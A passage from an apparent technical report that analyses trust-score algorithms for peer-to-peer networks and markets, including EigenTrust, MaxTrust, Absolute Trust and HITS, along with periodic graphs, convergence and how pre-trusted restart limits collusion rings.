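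The direction of the bridge matters as much as whether it exists. In the table below, any agent that gives trust across the bridge lowers its self-rating by the same amount.

| Trust between X and Y | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting from equal scores | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Y gives X 1% | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X gives Y 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each gives the other 1% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Y gives X 1%, X gives Y 0.1% | 10/21 | 1/21 | 10/21 |

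The graphs in the last two rows are irreducible and aperiodic, so by the Perron-Frobenius theorem their scores are unique and positive. But the scores are hardly more robust, because the ratio of Y's score to X's equals the ratio of the trust X gives Y to the trust Y gives X. If both bridges are based on only a few purchases, one more purchase could double or halve Y's score, even if there are hundreds of ratings inside each group.

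### How MaxTrust works

The usual remedy is to send part of the score back to pre-trusted agents in every round. Zhang and colleagues do this in their version of EigenTrust. They note that it ensures convergence, but that the shape of the graph still affects how well the scores reflect trustworthiness. Afanador and colleagues change the arithmetic instead. Their algorithm, MaxTrust, uses max-plus algebra, which replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers and replaces multiplication with addition.

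1. Mark the missing links. Where two agents have a link, the trust matrix keeps c_ij, even if it is zero. Where they have none, the entry becomes minus infinity.
2. Sort the agents into blocks. Agents who can all reach each other go into the same block, and the blocks go in an order that leaves only minus infinity below the diagonal. This is the normal form of the matrix. P, Q and R each make up a block of their own.
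3. Change the update rule. An agent's new score is no longer a sum over its raters but the best offer from any one of them: t_j(k+1) = max_i (c_ij + t_i(k)).
4. Find each block's own growth rate. Scores now grow from round to round instead of settling, and for a block by itself the growth per round equals the highest average trust around any loop of arrows in it.
5. Pass the rates on. Starting with a block that no outsider trusts, give each block the larger of its own rate and the rates of the blocks that trust it.
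6. Choose a number of rounds, T, and read off the scores. Each one is an offset plus T times the growth rate.

*Methods and Applications of (max,+) Linear Algebra* describes a taxi driver who always picks the best-paying sequence of trips. Staying within city 1 pays $5 a trip, and shuttling between the airport and city 2 also averages $5. A driver who starts in city 3 can't leave and earns $2 a trip. Long-run income depends only on the best loop of trips the driver can reach. In MaxTrust the direction is reversed, so an agent's growth rate comes from the best loop whose trust can reach the agent.

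The block-by-block procedure comes from work unrelated to trust. Retchkiman Königsberg (2009), in *Modeling and Analysis of the Metro-bus Public Transport System in Mexico City*, used it to work out a timetable. One loop of the route has steps of 4.91, 1.66 and 3.25 minutes, an average of 3.27, so the line can run a bus every five minutes. Taking the maximum makes sense there because a bus that waits for connections can't leave until the last one arrives, but doing the same for trust needs a separate justification.

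### What the new scores mean

We apply these rules to the examples, starting every agent at 0 and counting every absent arrow as a missing link. After 100 rounds, the scores are as follows.

| Trust matrix | EigenTrust limit | MaxTrust after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z with no bridge | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 from equal scores | 75, 100, 75 |
| X, Y, Z when Y gives X 1% | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 98.02, 99, 97.28 |
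| P, Q, R | 0, 0, 1 | 10, 80, 100 |

MaxTrust does what its designers intended for P, Q and R. A buyer who can't use R now has a reason to prefer Q to P. Y also no longer loses everything by trusting X a little.

Unfortunately, the new ranking comes from self-ratings. P, Q and R grow by 0.1, 0.8 and 1 per round, exactly their ratings of themselves. Y comes first in the top row although nobody else has ever rated it. Banning self-ratings would help only in part, because two agents who rate each other would still form a loop, and if they gave each other all their trust, they would grow at the maximum rate of 1. The bridge also still has a large effect, but now the recipient's score jumps. Y's 1% trust in X lifts X from 75 to 98.02, because X inherits Y's growth rate however little Y trusts it.

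MaxTrust also ignores corroboration. In the earlier example, B and C each receive half of A's trust, and B also receives half of C's. EigenTrust therefore scores B at 3/9 and C at 2/9. MaxTrust ranks A first and ties B and C, because it counts only the strongest endorsement each receives, which in both cases is A's. Similarly, a supplier with one enthusiastic customer could tie with a supplier who has a thousand.

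MaxTrust's results also continue to depend on the starting scores. X and Z have symmetrical ratings, and EigenTrust always ends up splitting their group's score evenly between them. With MaxTrust, if X starts one point ahead of Z, it stays half a point ahead permanently. Gaubert and Max Plus explain that an irreducible matrix in this algebra has only one eigenvalue but can have several eigenvectors that aren't multiples of each other. Afanador and colleagues allow random starting scores, so in a case like this the random draw decides the ranking.

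The designers' main argument for MaxTrust is that it separates distrust, recorded as zero, from a lack of information, recorded as minus infinity. The distinction is useful, but max-plus algebra adds the zero where ordinary algebra would multiply by it, so a rater passes its whole score on to an agent it distrusts instead of passing on nothing. An agent can therefore score higher when it is distrusted than when it is unknown. If the zeros in the matrix for P, Q and R recorded bad dealings instead of missing links, P would have 99 points after 100 rounds instead of 10, and Q would have 99 instead of 80.

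Taking logarithms of the trust values first would avoid this. Gaubert and Max Plus note that max-plus algebra on logarithms is equivalent to ordinary arithmetic with addition replaced by the maximum and multiplication unchanged. A score would then depend on the strongest chain of trust, where a chain's strength is the product of the trust values along it. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so distrust and ignorance would again be indistinguishable.

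### The test of MaxTrust

Afanador and colleagues compared the two algorithms on simulated networks of routers that had to choose a neighbour to carry their data. Each network began with four routers, connected as a tree, as a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around) or at random. Honest routers broadcast their trust values correctly, while malicious ones broadcast either zero or a value that started at 0.5 and decayed. In one scenario the network stayed fixed. In the other two, between two and six routers joined after every five interactions, and either half or a third of the newcomers were malicious. They ran each combination 100 times, with 100 time steps per run.

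In all nine comparisons, MaxTrust's scores at the end of the run had the smallest average distance from the dominant eigenvector of the trust matrix.

| Scenario | Network | MaxTrust | EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | Random | 0.035 | 0.516 |
| | Torus | 0.074 | 0.802 |
| | Tree | 0.068 | 1.106 |
| Half of newcomers malicious | Random | 0.028 | 0.221 |
| | Torus | 0.036 | 0.097 |
| | Tree | 0.029 | 0.176 |
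| A third of newcomers malicious | Random | 0.016 | 0.080 |
| | Torus | 0.020 | 0.125 |
| | Tree | 0.031 | 0.129 |

The gap ranges from a factor of about 3 to about 16, but closeness to the dominant eigenvector is an odd measure. For P, Q and R that eigenvector is (0, 0, 1), which Afanador and colleagues call uninformative, so an algorithm that got close to it would have reproduced the problem. The results also don't include how often routers chose a malicious neighbour, which is what a user would care about.

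It is also doubtful that the target vector reflected much of how the routers behaved. Routers began with random trust in their neighbours, and each interaction moved that trust by 0.0001. With ten interactions per time step, a router's trust in a neighbour could move by only about 0.1 over the whole run, so the random starting values probably accounted for much of the final matrix. Afanador and colleagues leave guarantees on the rate of convergence and resistance to attack for future work.

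### Averaging ratings instead of dividing trust

Absolute Trust, the rival algorithm by Awasthi and Singh, changes the rule for combining ratings but keeps ordinary arithmetic. Agents rate each other from 1 for the worst service to 10 for the best, and zero means only that two agents haven't dealt with each other. The algorithm can therefore distinguish bad service from no record without using minus infinity.

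Raters don't normalise their grades. An agent's score combines two averages over the agents who have rated it, both weighted by the raters' own scores:

t_i = (R_i^p × S_i^q)^(1/(p+q))

R_i is the average grade agent i has received, and S_i is the average score of the agents who gave the grades. The constants p and q set the balance between them, and Awasthi and Singh use 3 and 1 in their simulations. Because the score is an average, not a sum, having more customers doesn't raise it by itself. It also stays on the scale from 1 to 10, so a buyer can refuse to deal with anyone below 5.5. A buyer can't set a fixed cutoff like this with EigenTrust, because its scores are relative.

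In simulations with 10,000 transactions among 100 peers, up to 45% of them malicious, Absolute Trust led to a higher proportion of genuine downloads than EigenTrust. Some of that advantage may come from the threshold rather than the scores, since a peer using Absolute Trust could turn down every offer and search again.

The convergence theorem for Absolute Trust assumes an irreducible matrix, as does EigenTrust's guarantee of unique positive scores. The original proof covered only starting scores close to the solution. Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Generalized Analysis of Convergence of Absolute Trust in Peer to Peer Networks*, extend the argument to distant starting scores but still assume irreducibility. In their four-agent example, starting scores of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (100, 300, 200, 100) both lead to (6.16, 5.17, 5.58, 4.67), after ten and eleven rounds, respectively.

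Both proofs rely on the false claim that if two irreducible matrices have 1 as their largest eigenvalue and share the eigenvector for it, then repeatedly multiplying any vector by the difference between the matrices shrinks it to zero. A counterexample needs only two agents. In the first matrix, each agent gives 99% of its trust to itself and 1% to the other agent, and in the second matrix these percentages are swapped. Multiplying the vector (1, −1) by the difference scales it by 1.96 each time, so it grows without limit. Absolute Trust may well converge on the networks people would use it for, as it did in the examples, but these papers don't prove it.

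Irreducibility may also be a stronger assumption than Absolute Trust needs. An agent's score depends only on the agents who rated it, directly or through others, and rating others doesn't use up a fixed supply of trust. If two groups have no ratings between them, their scores are independent, so there is no shared total for the starting vector to divide between them. If one group rates another and gets no ratings back, the first group's scores don't drain into the second.

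The method still needs a default score for newcomers, because both averages are zero divided by zero for an agent that nobody has rated. Scores from separate groups are also comparable only if the groups grade by the same standard. For example, two agents who have dealt only with each other and always give each other 10 will both score 10, while the best of the four agents in Awasthi and Singh's example scores 6.16.

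## Trust graphs that cycle: rings and two-sided markets

The scores in the split and draining networks settled, but on unhelpful values. If the trust matrix stays fixed, scores can fail to settle only when the network contains a closed group with a period of 2 or more.

Each round multiplies every component of the starting vector by its eigenvalue. A component whose eigenvalue has absolute value 1 but isn't 1 therefore keeps changing without shrinking. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses the component's sign every round, while a complex cube root of 1 returns the component to its original value every third round.

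Only periodic closed groups have such eigenvalues. *Perron-Frobenius Theory of Nonnegative Matrices*, a textbook chapter, describes how a group with period h divides into h classes, where the members of each class trust only members of the next. In every round, each class's entire score passes to the next class. If the group is the whole network, the scores converge only when all the classes start with the same total.

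### One client and three suppliers

Markets easily fall into two such classes. Suppose a client has bought from three suppliers and was equally happy with all of them, and each supplier has rated the client well as a customer. Nobody has rated anyone on their own side. The client then gives each supplier a third of its trust, and each supplier gives the client all of its trust. (If only clients rate, the suppliers have no arrows of their own, which is a different problem.)

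| Round | Client | Each supplier | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1.0 |
| Stationary vector | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

The suppliers start with 3/4 of the total score between them and pass it all to the client, while the client's 1/4 goes to the suppliers. The same swap happens in every round. The summed change stays at 1.0, so the program never meets any sensible tolerance for stopping. If the program caps the number of rounds, the client's score will be 1/4 with a cap of 100 and 3/4 with a cap of 101.

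A graph is bipartite if its members split into two sides and every arrow goes from one side to the other. *Network navigation using Page Rank random walks* (2020) proves that a random walk has −1 as an eigenvalue exactly when its graph is bipartite. But checking for −1 doesn't catch every period. The eigenvalues of a ring of three agents are the three cube roots of 1, which don't include −1.

The oscillation does little harm to a client who only wants to choose a supplier, because the three suppliers tie in every round, as they do in the stationary vector. In a larger two-sided market, the two sides keep swapping total scores, but the proportions within each side converge. If the clients start with a share s of the total score, then on even rounds each client's score approaches 2s times its stationary value, and each supplier's approaches 2(1 − s) times. *Step-by-Step Community Detection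 in Volume-Regular Graphs* (2019) uses a related effect to identify the two sides of a bipartite network. In its model, members repeatedly average their neighbours' values, and on even rounds each side settles on its own value.

This causes harm when a system compares scores across sides or against a fixed cutoff. If scores set voting weights, one more round could triple the client's vote. If one side starts with all of the score, everyone on the other side has a score of zero every second round.

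### How a test can miss the fault

Three agents who trust each other in a ring, A → B → C → A, look perfectly stable from equal scores. Each passes on 1/3 and receives 1/3, so nothing changes and the program reports convergence after one round. MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB software, uses a three-state ring as an example in its documentation. The software finds the stationary vector, 1/3 for each state, but from a different start the distribution goes

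(1, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 0)

and so on for ever.

Since 1/3 each is the right answer for the ring, the test gives no hint of trouble until something changes. Say an agent D joins, whom nobody has rated and who trusts only A. With equal starting scores for A, B, C and D, the rounds become

(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) → (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) → (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0) → (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) → (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0)

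so the lead passes from A to B to C and back to A. This is worse than the oscillation in the two-sided market, because a buyer choosing among the three gets a different answer depending on when the program stops.

Two-sided markets can also pass a convergence test by luck. With 50 clients and 50 suppliers, equal starting scores put half the total on each side, and the iteration converges. If one more supplier joins, the two sides' totals alternate between 50/101 and 51/101 indefinitely, with a summed change of about 0.02 per round.

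The same problem occurs in medical statistics. *Network Meta-analysis and Diffusion* (2026) applies a similar iteration to networks of treatments compared in clinical trials. Its first example converges to seven decimal places in 34 steps, but the procedure oscillates on bipartite networks. Trials that compare each drug only with a placebo form such a network, in which the placebo corresponds to the client.

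A better test starts with all the score on one member of a closed group. This makes the cyclic classes as unequal as possible, so the scores will oscillate if the group is periodic.

### Markets that only just break the period

Real markets are rarely strictly two-sided, because suppliers sometimes buy from one another. A single rating between two suppliers, honest or not, can be enough to make the trust graph aperiodic. Suppose each of the three suppliers now gives 98% of its trust to the client and 1% to each of the other two. A walker that starts at the client can return in two steps through one supplier or in three steps through two, so the period is 1. The iteration must therefore converge, but very slowly.

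If the client's score is x, the suppliers hold 1 − x and pass on 98% of it, so the client's next score is 0.98(1 − x). The stationary value is 49/99, or about 0.495. From equal scores the client's score goes

0.250 → 0.735 → 0.260 → 0.725 → 0.269 → …

The second eigenvalue is −0.98, so each round removes only 2% of the error, and the client's score takes 273 rounds to get within 0.001 of its limit.

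For networks in which links are mutual, *High Dimensional Random Walks and Colorful Expansion* (2016) cites a theorem by Luca Trevisan that the smallest eigenvalue stays well above −1 if every part of the graph is far from bipartite. A single nearly bipartite group with few links to the rest of the market can therefore slow the whole calculation.

### Averaging and mixing

In the original example, averaging two successive score vectors gives the stationary vector, with 1/2 for the client and 1/6 for each supplier. A group with period 3 needs an average over three successive rounds, and longer periods need correspondingly more rounds. A designer who doesn't know the period can average all the rounds so far, but this average converges slowly. The average of the client's first 99 scores is still off by 0.0025.

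Another fix is to mix each new vector with the previous one:

t(k+1) = (t(k) + C^T t(k)) / 2

This version also settles the example in one step. Mathematicians call it a lazy random walk, because the walker tosses a coin before each step and stays put if it lands heads. The lazy walk turns each eigenvalue λ into (1 + λ)/2, so −1 becomes 0. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026), a study of neural networks that process graphs, uses the lazy walk throughout for this reason. It adds that a walker who stays put less than half the time also avoids the period, but that negative eigenvalues may affect the speed of convergence. For example, if the walker stays put 10% of the time, −1 becomes −0.8.

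Mixing doesn't change the stationary vectors. If an ordinary round leaves a vector unchanged, a mixed round averages that vector with itself and leaves it unchanged too, and the converse also holds. The closed groups stay the same, so mixing doesn't fix zero scores or dependence on the starting vector. It makes the scores converge whatever the period, but convergence can be slow. On a ring of 100 agents, the second eigenvalue has magnitude about 0.9995, and the error can take roughly 1,400 rounds to halve.

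In effect, mixing makes every agent give half its trust to itself. This leaves the stationary scores unchanged because the share is the same for everyone. If the client alone actually rated itself, giving itself half its trust, that would also remove the period, but it would raise the client's stationary score from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the nearly periodic market, averaging the first two rounds cuts the client's error from 0.245 to 0.0024, but each further round removes only 2% of what is left. Mixing divides the error by 100 in every round. *Asymptotic Variance and Convergence Rates of Nearly-Periodic MCMC Algorithms* (Rosenthal, 2003) explains the difference. Averaging two successive vectors gives the same result as running the original iteration from a better starting vector, so it helps only once. For reversible walks, which look statistically the same run forwards or backwards, Rosenthal shows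 that with averaging, the error left after n rounds can be as large as about 1/(2en) of the original error, where e is 2.718….

Mixing slows convergence when the second eigenvalue is positive. In a market with two loosely connected clusters, for example, mixing can raise that eigenvalue from 0.98 to 0.99, so the error takes 69 rounds to halve instead of 34. Rosenthal allows for this by giving the mixed version twice as many steps.

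A designer who knows that a market is exactly two-sided can make the scores converge by starting each side with half the total score. *On Fast Computation of Directed Graph Laplacian Pseudo-Inverse* (2020) carries several vectors through the iteration at once, more of them than the period, which takes correspondingly more work per round. All these methods keep the original stationary vector. Kamvar and colleagues remove the period by restarting from pre-trusted peers, but this generally changes the scores too.

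### Scoring clients and suppliers separately

It may make more sense to score clients and suppliers on separate scales. HITS, which Jon Kleinberg developed in the late 1990s to rank web pages, gives each page two scores. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The algorithm rescales both sets of scores after every round. In a market, suppliers would have authority scores and clients would have hub scores, with ratings serving as links weighted by their size.

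HITS avoids oscillation because each full cycle follows the clients' ratings forwards and then back, and the matrix for that round trip has no negative eigenvalues. Farahat and colleagues proved that HITS can still give different final scores from different starting scores. Its scores also don't measure the same thing as EigenTrust's.

Take two clients, U and V, and two suppliers, M and N. U splits its trust evenly between M and N, while V gives all its trust to N. V pays late, so both suppliers give all their trust to U.

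| | U | V | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust, stationary vector | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HITS, hub scores for clients | 0.38 | 0.62 | | |
| HITS, authority scores for suppliers | | | 0.19 | 0.81 |

EigenTrust ignores V's opinion of N because no supplier trusts V. HITS gives that opinion heavy weight and even scores V above U, because V put all its trust in the supplier that the clients favour overall. A late payer may be a good judge of suppliers, so a buyer might reasonably prefer the HITS scores. But they would badly mislead a supplier deciding whom to give credit, since a hub score doesn't measure how a client treats its suppliers. Measuring that would take a second run of HITS on the suppliers' ratings of clients.

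Combining both sets of ratings in a single run doesn't work either. In the market with one client and three suppliers, the client's authority score would in every cycle grow ninefold relative to each supplier's, and the suppliers' scores would shrink to zero.

### Telling oscillation from slow convergence

The change from one score vector to the next, called the residual, usually shows how the iteration is behaving. The table compares the two versions of the client-supplier market with a market of two clusters, each giving 1% of its trust to the other. One cluster starts with three quarters of the score, spread evenly among its members, and every agent receives the same total trust from its own cluster. Changes and errors are sums of absolute values over all agents.

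| Market | Change in round 1 | Change in round 100 | Error after round 100 | Each change compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | Opposite direction, same size |
| Nearly two-sided | 0.970 | 0.131 | 0.065 | Opposite direction, 2% smaller |
| Two clusters | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.066 | Same direction, 2% smaller |

After 100 rounds the last two markets are about equally far from their limits, but the residual in the nearly two-sided market is almost a hundred times as large. Scores there jump from one side of the limit to the other, so each change is about twice the remaining error, and a program that waits for small changes will stop late. In the clustered market each change is far smaller than the error, so the same program will stop too soon.

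The direction of the changes is therefore worth recording as well as their size. Dividing one change in an agent's score by the previous change estimates the eigenvalue that dominates the error. For the client in the nearly two-sided market, the first two changes are +0.485 and −0.475, and their ratio is −0.98. If the ratio stays at −1, the scores are repeating every two rounds. To detect longer periods, the program can compare the current score vector with those from three, four or more rounds earlier. If the difference over h rounds shrinks towards zero while the difference over one round doesn't, the scores are repeating every h rounds.

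A program that holds all the ratings can also find the period exactly before it runs a single round. It picks a member of a closed group and finds the smallest number of steps, d(j), from that member to each other member j. For every arrow i → j inside the group, it then computes

d(i) + 1 − d(j)

The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. Starting from the client, the arrows to the suppliers give 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and the arrows back give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the period is 2. This search takes far less computation than raising the matrix to successive powers until every entry is positive, which can take up to n² − 2n + 2 powers for n agents, according to *Perron-Frobenius Theory of Nonnegative Matrices*. But the search gives a period of 1 for the nearly two-sided market, where only the residuals show how slowly the scores are settling.

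## Restarting from pre-trusted agents: what it repairs and what it costs

Averaging and mixing stop oscillation, but they leave the closed groups as they were. EigenTrust's own remedy deals with both problems. In every round, Kamvar and colleagues send a fixed share of the total score back to the pre-trusted agents:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) C^T t(k) + a p

The restart weight a is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a distribution over the agents that the designers trust in advance. With three such agents, p might give 1/3 to each and 0 to everyone else. This is equivalent to every agent giving a share a of its trust to the pre-trusted agents and dividing the remaining 1 − a according to its own experience. At each step, the random walker now has probability a of jumping to a pre-trusted agent instead of following a trust link. PageRank uses the same formula to rank web pages, traditionally with a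 = 0.15, which is usually reported as a damping factor (1 − a) of 0.85.

### Why the scores always settle

Apply one round to two different score vectors, x and y. The term a p is the same for both, so it cancels, and the difference between the results is (1 − a) C^T (x − y). Each agent passes on its own part of the difference in shares that sum to 1. Positive and negative parts may cancel where they meet, but they can't grow, so

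sum_j |x'_j − y'_j| ≤ (1 − a) sum_i |x_i − y_i|

where x' and y' are the vectors after the round. At a = 0.15, every round removes at least 15% of the gap between any two vectors. Mathematicians call such a procedure a contraction.

Each round brings any two different score vectors closer together, but two stationary vectors would stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one. At least one exists because the rows of the restarted matrix still sum to 1. Setting y to this vector shows that the scores converge to it from any starting point. The proof holds for any trust graph, including one that is split, draining or periodic.

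The inequality also gives a safe stopping rule, because the remaining error after any round is at most (1 − a)/a times the change in that round, or 5.7 times at a = 0.15. In the earlier market of two loosely linked clusters, without restart, the remaining error was 49 times the change.

Taher Haveliwala and Sepandar Kamvar proved the matching result about eigenvalues in *The Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix* (2003). The second eigenvalue of a restarted matrix is at most 1 − a in absolute value, and it equals 1 − a if the original graph has two or more closed groups. The abstract, as rubble88 (2003) copied it to a webmasters' forum in *More "Google" Related Research*, covers only the case in which every page gets a positive share of the restart. EigenTrust's p is zero for nearly everyone, but Nussbaum (2003), in *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix*, gives a shorter proof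 that allows zeros. The proof defines the overlap of two rows as the sum of the smaller entry in each column, and shows that the second eigenvalue is at most one minus the smallest overlap between any two rows. Every restarted row includes a·p, whose entries sum to a, so any two rows overlap by at least a.

*Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) proves a more precise result, that restart multiplies every eigenvalue except the leading 1 by exactly 1 − a. At a = 0.15, the −1 that made the client-supplier market oscillate becomes −0.85, and the extra 1 that made scores depend on the start in a split network becomes 0.85. However, the survey misstates the earlier theorem, giving the second eigenvalue as exactly 1 − a for every reducible graph and less for every irreducible one. The P, Q, R graph is reducible, but its second eigenvalue falls from 0.8 to 0.68, which is below 0.85.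 The client-supplier graph is irreducible, but its second eigenvalue is −0.85, which equals 1 − a in absolute value.

### How many rounds it takes

The contraction limits the number of rounds needed, and that limit doesn't depend on the number of agents. Cutting the starting error to 0.0001 of its size takes at most 88 rounds at a = 0.1, 57 at a = 0.15 and 14 at a = 0.5.

Real networks usually converge in fewer rounds than the bound. Ipsen, in *The Linear Algebra Aspects of PageRank*, reports tests on two web graphs, with about 282,000 and 683,000 pages. At a = 0.15 and a tolerance of 10^−8, the graphs took 69 and 65 rounds to converge, compared with a bound of 118.

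Kamvar and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers, and the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. They don't give the value of a, and they treated the scores as converged once they stopped changing significantly. If a was 0.15, ten rounds guarantee only that the error has fallen to 20% of its starting size. Reducing the error to 0.0001 in ten rounds would require a second eigenvalue of about 0.4 after restart, or 0.47 before it. A simulated network in which peers download from all over the network could well have converged that fast, but a market of loosely linked clusters could need nearly all of the 57 rounds that guarantee an error of 0.0001.

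The ranking may settle before the scores do. Langville and Meyer cite experiments by Haveliwala in which as few as ten rounds gave a good approximate ordering of web pages. *Extrapolation Methods for Accelerating PageRank Computations* (Kamvar, Haveliwala and colleagues, 2003) tracked the top 100 results for 27 queries on a crawl of 80 million pages, but there the disagreement between successive rankings fell almost exactly in step with the change in the scores.

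No theorem guarantees that pattern, and Ipsen constructs a case where it fails. Ten agents stand in a ring, each trusting only the next, and only agent 1 is pre-trusted. The scores start from p, as Kamvar and colleagues recommend, so agent 1 begins with the entire score. After ten rounds at a = 0.15, agent 1 has 0.35, agent 2 has 0.13, and all ten agents are in the right order. One round later, agent 2 leads agent 1 by 0.29 to 0.18. This ranking is worse, because the scores converge to 0.19 for agent 1 and 0.16 for agent 2. The order changes because about 20% of the total after ten rounds is starting score that has never restarted. All of it is at agent 1, and the next round passes most of it to agent 2.

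### Agents beyond the reach of the pre-trusted set

Restart guarantees convergence. Kamvar and colleagues write that it does so by making the matrix irreducible and aperiodic, but the matrix need not be irreducible. Restart adds an arrow from every agent to each pre-trusted agent, and no others. The restarted graph therefore has exactly one closed group, made up of the pre-trusted agents and everyone they can reach along trust arrows. This group is aperiodic because a walker at a pre-trusted agent can restart at the same agent, returning in one step. Agents outside the group can't be reached from it, so if there are any, the matrix is reducible.

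PageRank usually gives every page a positive entry in p, which makes the restarted matrix irreducible. Ipsen allows p to contain zeros and lists the restarted matrix as reducible, but with a unique score vector.

An agent outside the closed group doesn't merely score low. The stationary vector satisfies

t = a p + (1 − a) C^T t

Substituting the whole right-hand side for the t at its end, again and again, gives

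t = a sum_k (1 − a)^k (C^T)^k p

with k running from 0 upwards. The part left over after n substitutions sums to (1 − a)^n, which shrinks to nothing. Entry j of (C^T)^k p is the probability that a walker who starts at a pre-trusted agent is at j after k steps. It is positive only if a chain of exactly k arrows leads from some pre-trusted agent to j. Since no term is negative, nothing can cancel, and t_j is exactly zero if and only if no such chain exists for any k (for a strictly between 0 and 1).

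The series also shows how far the influence of p extends. An agent's score is the probability that a walker stops there, if the walker starts at a pre-trusted agent and has a chance a of stopping before each step. The average walk lasts 5.7 steps at a = 0.15 and one step at a = 0.5. If the shortest path to an agent from the pre-trusted set is ten steps, that agent can score at most 20% of the total at a = 0.15 and at most 0.1% at a = 0.5, however good its ratings.

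In the draining example, where trust flows only from P towards R, pre-trusting only P with a = 0.15 gives P, Q and R scores of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.60. Pre-trusting only Q gives P a score of zero, and pre-trusting only R gives both P and Q zero, the same result as with no restart. Spreading p evenly over all three gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71, which at least ranks Q above P.

In a network made up of separate closed groups, each group's total score equals its share of p. Each round, the group keeps 1 − a of its total and receives a times its share of p, so its total stays constant only when it equals that share. Restart makes the scores unique because the designers' choice of p, rather than the starting vector, now determines how the total is divided among the groups. If all the pre-trusted agents in the market of 300 honest suppliers and 300 swindlers are honest, the swindlers score zero. But 300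 honest newcomers who had dealt only with each other would also score zero.

Restarting also weakens the effect of the one per cent bridge from Y to X, which otherwise reduces Y's score to zero. With p spread evenly over X, Y and Z and a = 0.15, the bridge lowers Y's score only from 0.333 to 0.315.

### What a closed ring keeps

Kamvar and colleagues also introduced restart to limit malicious groups whose members give all their trust to one another. Suppose honest agents are fooled now and then and give such a ring a share e of their trust, while every pre-trusted agent is honest and outside the ring. If the ring's share of the total score is r, one round leaves it with

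r = (1 − a)(r + e(1 − r))

because it keeps its own trust and receives e of everybody else's. Solving for r gives

r = (1 − a)e / (a + e − ae)

Without a restart, the ring ends up with all the reputation, however small e is. If one of the pre-trusted agents belongs to the ring, the numerator gains a term ab, where b is that agent's share of p. The table uses e = 0.01, and its last column assumes three pre-trusted agents with equal shares of p, one of whom is in the ring.

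| Restart weight | Ring's share, pre-trusted agents all honest | Ring's share, one of three in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 5.4% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 34% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% |

Even a small restart weight helps a great deal, but the ring still gains from being closed. At a = 0.15 its members hold 5.4% of the total trust, whereas they would hold 0.8% if they passed all their trust back to honest agents. Doubling the leak to 2% would nearly double the ring's share, to about 10%.

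Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted agent may belong to a malicious collective, and the last column quantifies the harm if one does. When one of three pre-trusted agents belongs to the ring, the ring gains more score than it could by fooling honest agents one per cent of the time. Raising the restart weight a doesn't help much, because it also sends more score to the infiltrator.

### The price of a heavier restart

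Increasing a improves the values in the middle column but makes the scores depend less on agents' dealings with each other. At a = 1 the scores equal p, and agents' dealings have no effect on them. Langville and Meyer describe the same trade-off for web search, where a heavier restart speeds up convergence but makes less use of the links between pages.

In the original example of A, B and C, C ranked last. If the designers vouch for C alone, p can quickly override the ratings.

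| Restart weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With no restart, the ratings put B well ahead of C. At the usual restart weight of 0.15, C has already overtaken B, though no agent has changed its behavior.

This matters most when a pre-trusted agent also sells something. If the designers pre-trust one of the client's three equally good suppliers, then at a = 0.15 that supplier scores 0.28 and its two rivals score 0.13 each. Under the probabilistic rule, it would win more than half the orders. A simple correction is to subtract a p from the final scores before using them to choose, which lowers the favoured supplier's score by 0.15 and restores the tie. Agents that a pre-trusted agent rates well still keep their advantage, which restart is meant to give them.

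The best value of a depends on the market. A designer who expects rings to attract 1% of honest trust can limit them to about 5% of the score with a = 0.15. But if the pre-trusted agents have dealt with only a small part of the market, the same weight also keeps most of the score near that part. Better information about e, or a wider pre-trusted set, would improve the scores more than fine-tuning a.

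### Who chooses the pre-trusted set

Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the designers and the first few members to join as pre-trusted agents, reasoning that these people have little reason to wreck a network they helped build. They recommend keeping the set very small to avoid admitting a member of a malicious group, and they leave the method of selection to later research. The argument for trusting early members suits a volunteer file-sharing network better than a market, where the first to join may be the vendors with the most to gain.

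They also thought that pre-trusted agents could remain anonymous, since in their simulations these agents scored above average but rarely had the highest scores. Anonymity is hard to maintain in a large network. Each pre-trusted agent scores at least a times its share of p, so three equally weighted agents would each score at least 0.05 when a = 0.15. Because the scores sum to 1, at most 20 agents can have 0.05 or more, however large the market. Anyone who can see the scores could therefore narrow the pre-trusted set to at most 20 candidates to bribe or impersonate.

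Spreading p over all members avoids both the secrecy problem and the zero scores, but it rewards anyone who can create identities. Kamvar and colleagues note in their PageRank study that a heavy uniform restart gives every page a fixed bonus, which spammers can pool to raise the rank of chosen pages. A ring that controls half the identities in a market would get half of p and, by the ring formula, would hold 53% of the total score at a = 0.15 and e = 0.01.

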